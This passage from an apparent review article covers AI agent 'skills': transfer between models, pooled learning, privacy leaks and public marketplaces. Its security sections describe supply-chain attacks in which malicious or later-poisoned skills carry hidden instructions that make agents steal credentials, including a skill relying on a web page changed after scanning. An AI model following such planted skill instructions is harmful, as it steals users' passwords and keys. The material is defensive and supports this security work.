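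Huang and colleagues also gave all six models the same spreadsheet skill, drawn from GPT-5.4's trajectories. It helped every model, but the gain ranged from 1.8 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.5 with Qwen3.5-35B. A skill drawn from the trajectories of the weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. The effects differed partly because skills led GPT-5.4 to calculate answers directly and check them, but led Qwen3.5-9B to attempt complicated workbook operations that it carried out less reliably.

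Other studies found more benefit in skills from weak models. *SkillMentor* (2026) moved sets of skills between eight models, and every transferred set beat having no skill. Strong models often did nearly as well with a weaker model's skills as with their own, perhaps because weaker models make more kinds of mistakes to learn from. Weaker models gained less from a stronger model's skills than from their own. In *WikiSkill* (2026), skills from two Qwen models raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on LiveMath from 33.0% to 67.5% and 73.9%, but skills with workarounds for one model's weaknesses could harm another model's performance. The relative strength of two models is therefore not enough to predict whether a skill will transfer between them.

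Reading the skill may not help either. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 151 pairs of skills and pick the one that would work better. It was right 46.4% of the time overall, but only 15.8% of the time when the skills' performance differed by at least five points. The better skills tended to explain how a failure happens, give a specific remedy and list risky actions to avoid. Given those three criteria, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 73.8% of the time, although the researchers had derived the criteria from pairs in the same experiment. A second test gave stronger evidence. Adding the criteria to the writer's instructions improved the skills in all nine settings tested, by an average of 1.55 points.

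### Pooling experience across users and agents

One user rarely produces enough evidence to distinguish a general fault in a skill from an unusual case. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore pools experience from many users of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on their own computers. It uploads the full record of each session, including the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and their results. A central model groups the records by skill, compares successes with failures, and edits the skill or writes a new one. At night, the system runs the old and new versions in idle users' environments on tasks from that day, and a model decides which did better. All users get the accepted versions the next day.

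Ma and colleagues simulated eight users over six days, with Qwen3-Max as the model throughout. They report results for four of the benchmark's six task types.

| Type of task | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 30.0% | 34.6% |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Safety | 24.0% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

The gains after day 2 are doubtful. According to the paper's nightly logs, the later rises in search and safety each followed a night when the system retested unchanged skills and got a higher score. These retests account for 4.6 of the 11.8 points gained in search and the whole gain in safety. The study also has no comparison with eight agents learning separately, so it doesn't show how much pooling added. *Practice Makes Unsafe* describes SkillClaw as ungated, with every session feeding into updates whether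 or not the task succeeded, so a company that installs it should check that the nightly comparison is running.

Some of what SkillClaw learns is useful only to people with the same set-up. In a smaller test, the score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100% once a skill included missing details of the environment, such as where to put the file. Those details could mislead someone using a different system.

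The full session records also create a privacy risk. An invoice agent's sessions would contain suppliers' bank details and employees' emails, and Ma and colleagues describe no step that removes such information before the upload. Turning the records into skills doesn't reliably remove it. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) studied skills that models write to imitate a particular person, and scored how much of that person's private and identifying information the skills contained. GPT-5.4's skills scored between 55.2 and 66.2 overall, and between 88 and 92 for communication style. An invoice procedure needs far less personal detail, so ordinary skills would probably score lower.

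A company can test for leaks before it pools real sessions. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) plants invented private facts in users' working folders, such as a half-completed loan application in a file with a neutral name. It then checks whether these facts appear in the session record, the user's own memory or another user's memory. The test uses a separate definition of private information for each user, since people disagree about what is private.

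Coding agents can pool experience from benchmark tasks without any user data. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, extend the idea behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents learn only from their own branch of the archive. Each round picks the two agents with the highest values of

score × √novelty,

where novelty measures how much an agent's pattern of solved tasks differs from those of its four nearest neighbours. The two agents share their past code changes, and each contributes an attempted repair, the log and the result from one unsolved task. Each agent reads everything in the pool and then edits its own code, so no central editor merges the changes.

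The group method scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 56.7%, with the same number of new agents and similar costs of about $13,000 per SWE-bench run. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. The group method's best SWE-bench agent had contributions from 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the Darwin Gödel Machine's best. However, the SWE-bench scores may cover different tasks. No whole number of successes on the full 500 tasks gives 56.7%, but 34 out of 60 does. The 71.0% score is possible with 500 tasks but not with 60. The improved agents also beat the starting agents when Weng and colleagues switched to other GPT and Claude models, probably because the useful edits changed tools and workflow instead of adding instructions for one model.

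### From a folder format to two million listings

Strangers share skills mostly through public collections called registries or marketplaces. These collections grew quickly after Anthropic introduced its SKILL.md format in October 2025. Google's agent toolkit, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw can also use the format. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found 31,132 different skills on two marketplaces in December 2025. A later snapshot, taken by Li and colleagues for SkillsBench, held 2,014,000 entries, 1,773,213 of them from marketplaces.

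That total overstates how many distinct skills are available. Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so a skill on both GitHub and a marketplace counts twice. They obtained files for only 767,430 entries, partly because owners had deleted repositories or made them private.

Estimates of duplication depend on what counts as a copy. *Agent Skills: A Data-Driven Analysis of Claude Skills* (2026) grouped a marketplace's listings by name and found that nearly half were duplicates. Name matching can overstate duplication, because two developers may independently write a skill called "code-review". *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) collected 224,270 packages from two marketplaces and kept 175,891 after removing exact copies, very short files and files not in English. Exact copies therefore made up at most 22% of that collection, though exact matching misses a copy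 with even one changed word. Duplication may make it hard for a buyer to find the original and know who maintains it.

Popularity figures are little help in choosing a skill. Some marketplaces show stars and others show downloads (*Beyond Maliciousness*, 2026), and both figures change daily. A download count includes people who tried a skill once and deleted it, and it doesn't show whether the skill improved their results. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), marketplace ratings mainly assess the package itself and can't establish whether it works in another setting. Popularity is also weak evidence of safety, because malicious skills can attract many downloads.

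### Malicious skills and security vendors' claims

In February 2026 the security company Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had audited on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, were malicious. Of these, 335 were part of one campaign to install software that steals passwords and account keys. The Hacker News reported that, at the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. One account had uploaded more than 300 infected skills, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*.

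Koi (2026) later counted 824 malicious skills among the more than 10,700 on ClawHub. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen from 12% to about 8%. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17% for OpenClaw's first few weeks. These companies sell protection against such threats, so their figures are best treated as vendors' claims.

ClawHub responded by adding a reporting button, and it hides a skill after more than three users flag it. It then added automatic scanning through VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. ClawHub now approves skills that look harmless, labels suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans all active skills daily. But The Decoder points out that the scanner can't catch carefully written instructions that manipulate a model, since these may contain no malicious code.

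In June, the security firm AIR exposed another gap by publishing a skill that relied on an outside web page, which AIR could change after the skill was scanned. The skill was harmless and collected only the user's email address. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner AIR tried marked it safe. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. GitHub stars and the project's reputation gave no warning either, according to The Hacker News (2026).

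In August, Zenity Labs reported a larger case on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers had copied existing skills and waited until the copies became popular before adding instructions to steal credentials. One family of these skills displayed more than 1.7 million installs, although TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that this is not a count of individual users. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* includes an archived page from July that shows the skills trending. Zenity (2026) announced its findings alongside its own scanning service, so these too are a vendor's claims. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills, but users still have to delete the copies they installed.

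### Defences and their limits

| Defence | What it helps prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed publishers | Someone posing as a trusted publisher or altering a package | A dishonest publisher or a stolen signing key |
| Pinned versions | Automatic updates that nobody has checked | Faults in the chosen version, which also gets no security fixes |
| Bundled content | Changes to outside pages after the review | Harmful material inside the package |
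| Declared permissions | Access that the skill has no reason to need | Anything the skill does beyond its declaration, unless the scaffold enforces it |
| Isolation | Access to the company's real files and accounts | Misuse of any access the skill needs for its job |
| Repeated scanning | Known malware, including malware added later | New malware and harmful instructions in ordinary language |
| Removal of installed copies | Further harm from a known bad skill | Later use of data it has already stolen |

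For the skills Zenity found, pinning would have protected people who installed them before the harmful update, but not those who installed them afterwards. Bundling would have put the text from AIR's web page inside the package, so changing it would have required a new version. Neither would have stopped a ClawHub skill that was malicious from the start.

Signing makes reviewers' work easier because they can check publishers as well as packages. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) used a copy of the skills.sh registry with 133,149 skills from only 8,808 publishers. But a signature proves only who published a package and that nobody has changed it since, so a signed skill from an honest publisher can still be bad.

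Isolation limits the damage when the other checks fail. Unit 42 explains that an installed skill acts with the agent's authority, so it can use any account the agent is logged in to. For example, a skill that reformats invoices should run where it can't access the company's bank account. A skill that prepares payments needs some access to payment data, so the company should have a person approve the payments or have the bank limit them.

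To remove a skill, a company needs a record of which agents have which version. If the skill was malicious, the company must also change every password and key the skill could have read, because stolen credentials still work after the files are deleted.

### Adopting a stranger's skill

Suppose the invoice company finds a public skill for matching bank payments to invoices. It could check the skill in this order:

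1. Compare the skill's tools, file layout, permissions and task with the company's own, and confirm that the company's model can follow it.
2. Find the original publisher and save one exact version. Armor1, a security vendor, recommends treating a new skill like any other outside software that a program depends on.
3. Read every file, including the scripts. Reject the skill if it needs access unrelated to matching payments, and copy any outside reference material it uses into the package.
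4. Scan the package, then run it in isolation with invented invoices and no real credentials.
5. Set the permissions it will have in use, and record which agents will receive it.
6. Run the company's agent on the same settled invoices with and without the skill.

The final test, like the one for the agent's own edits, uses held-out invoices, repeated runs and a count of repairs and regressions. An accountant should review every regression before approving the skill, since one mishandled payment could cost more than several repairs save. The company should repeat the test when it changes its model or accepts a new version of the skill.
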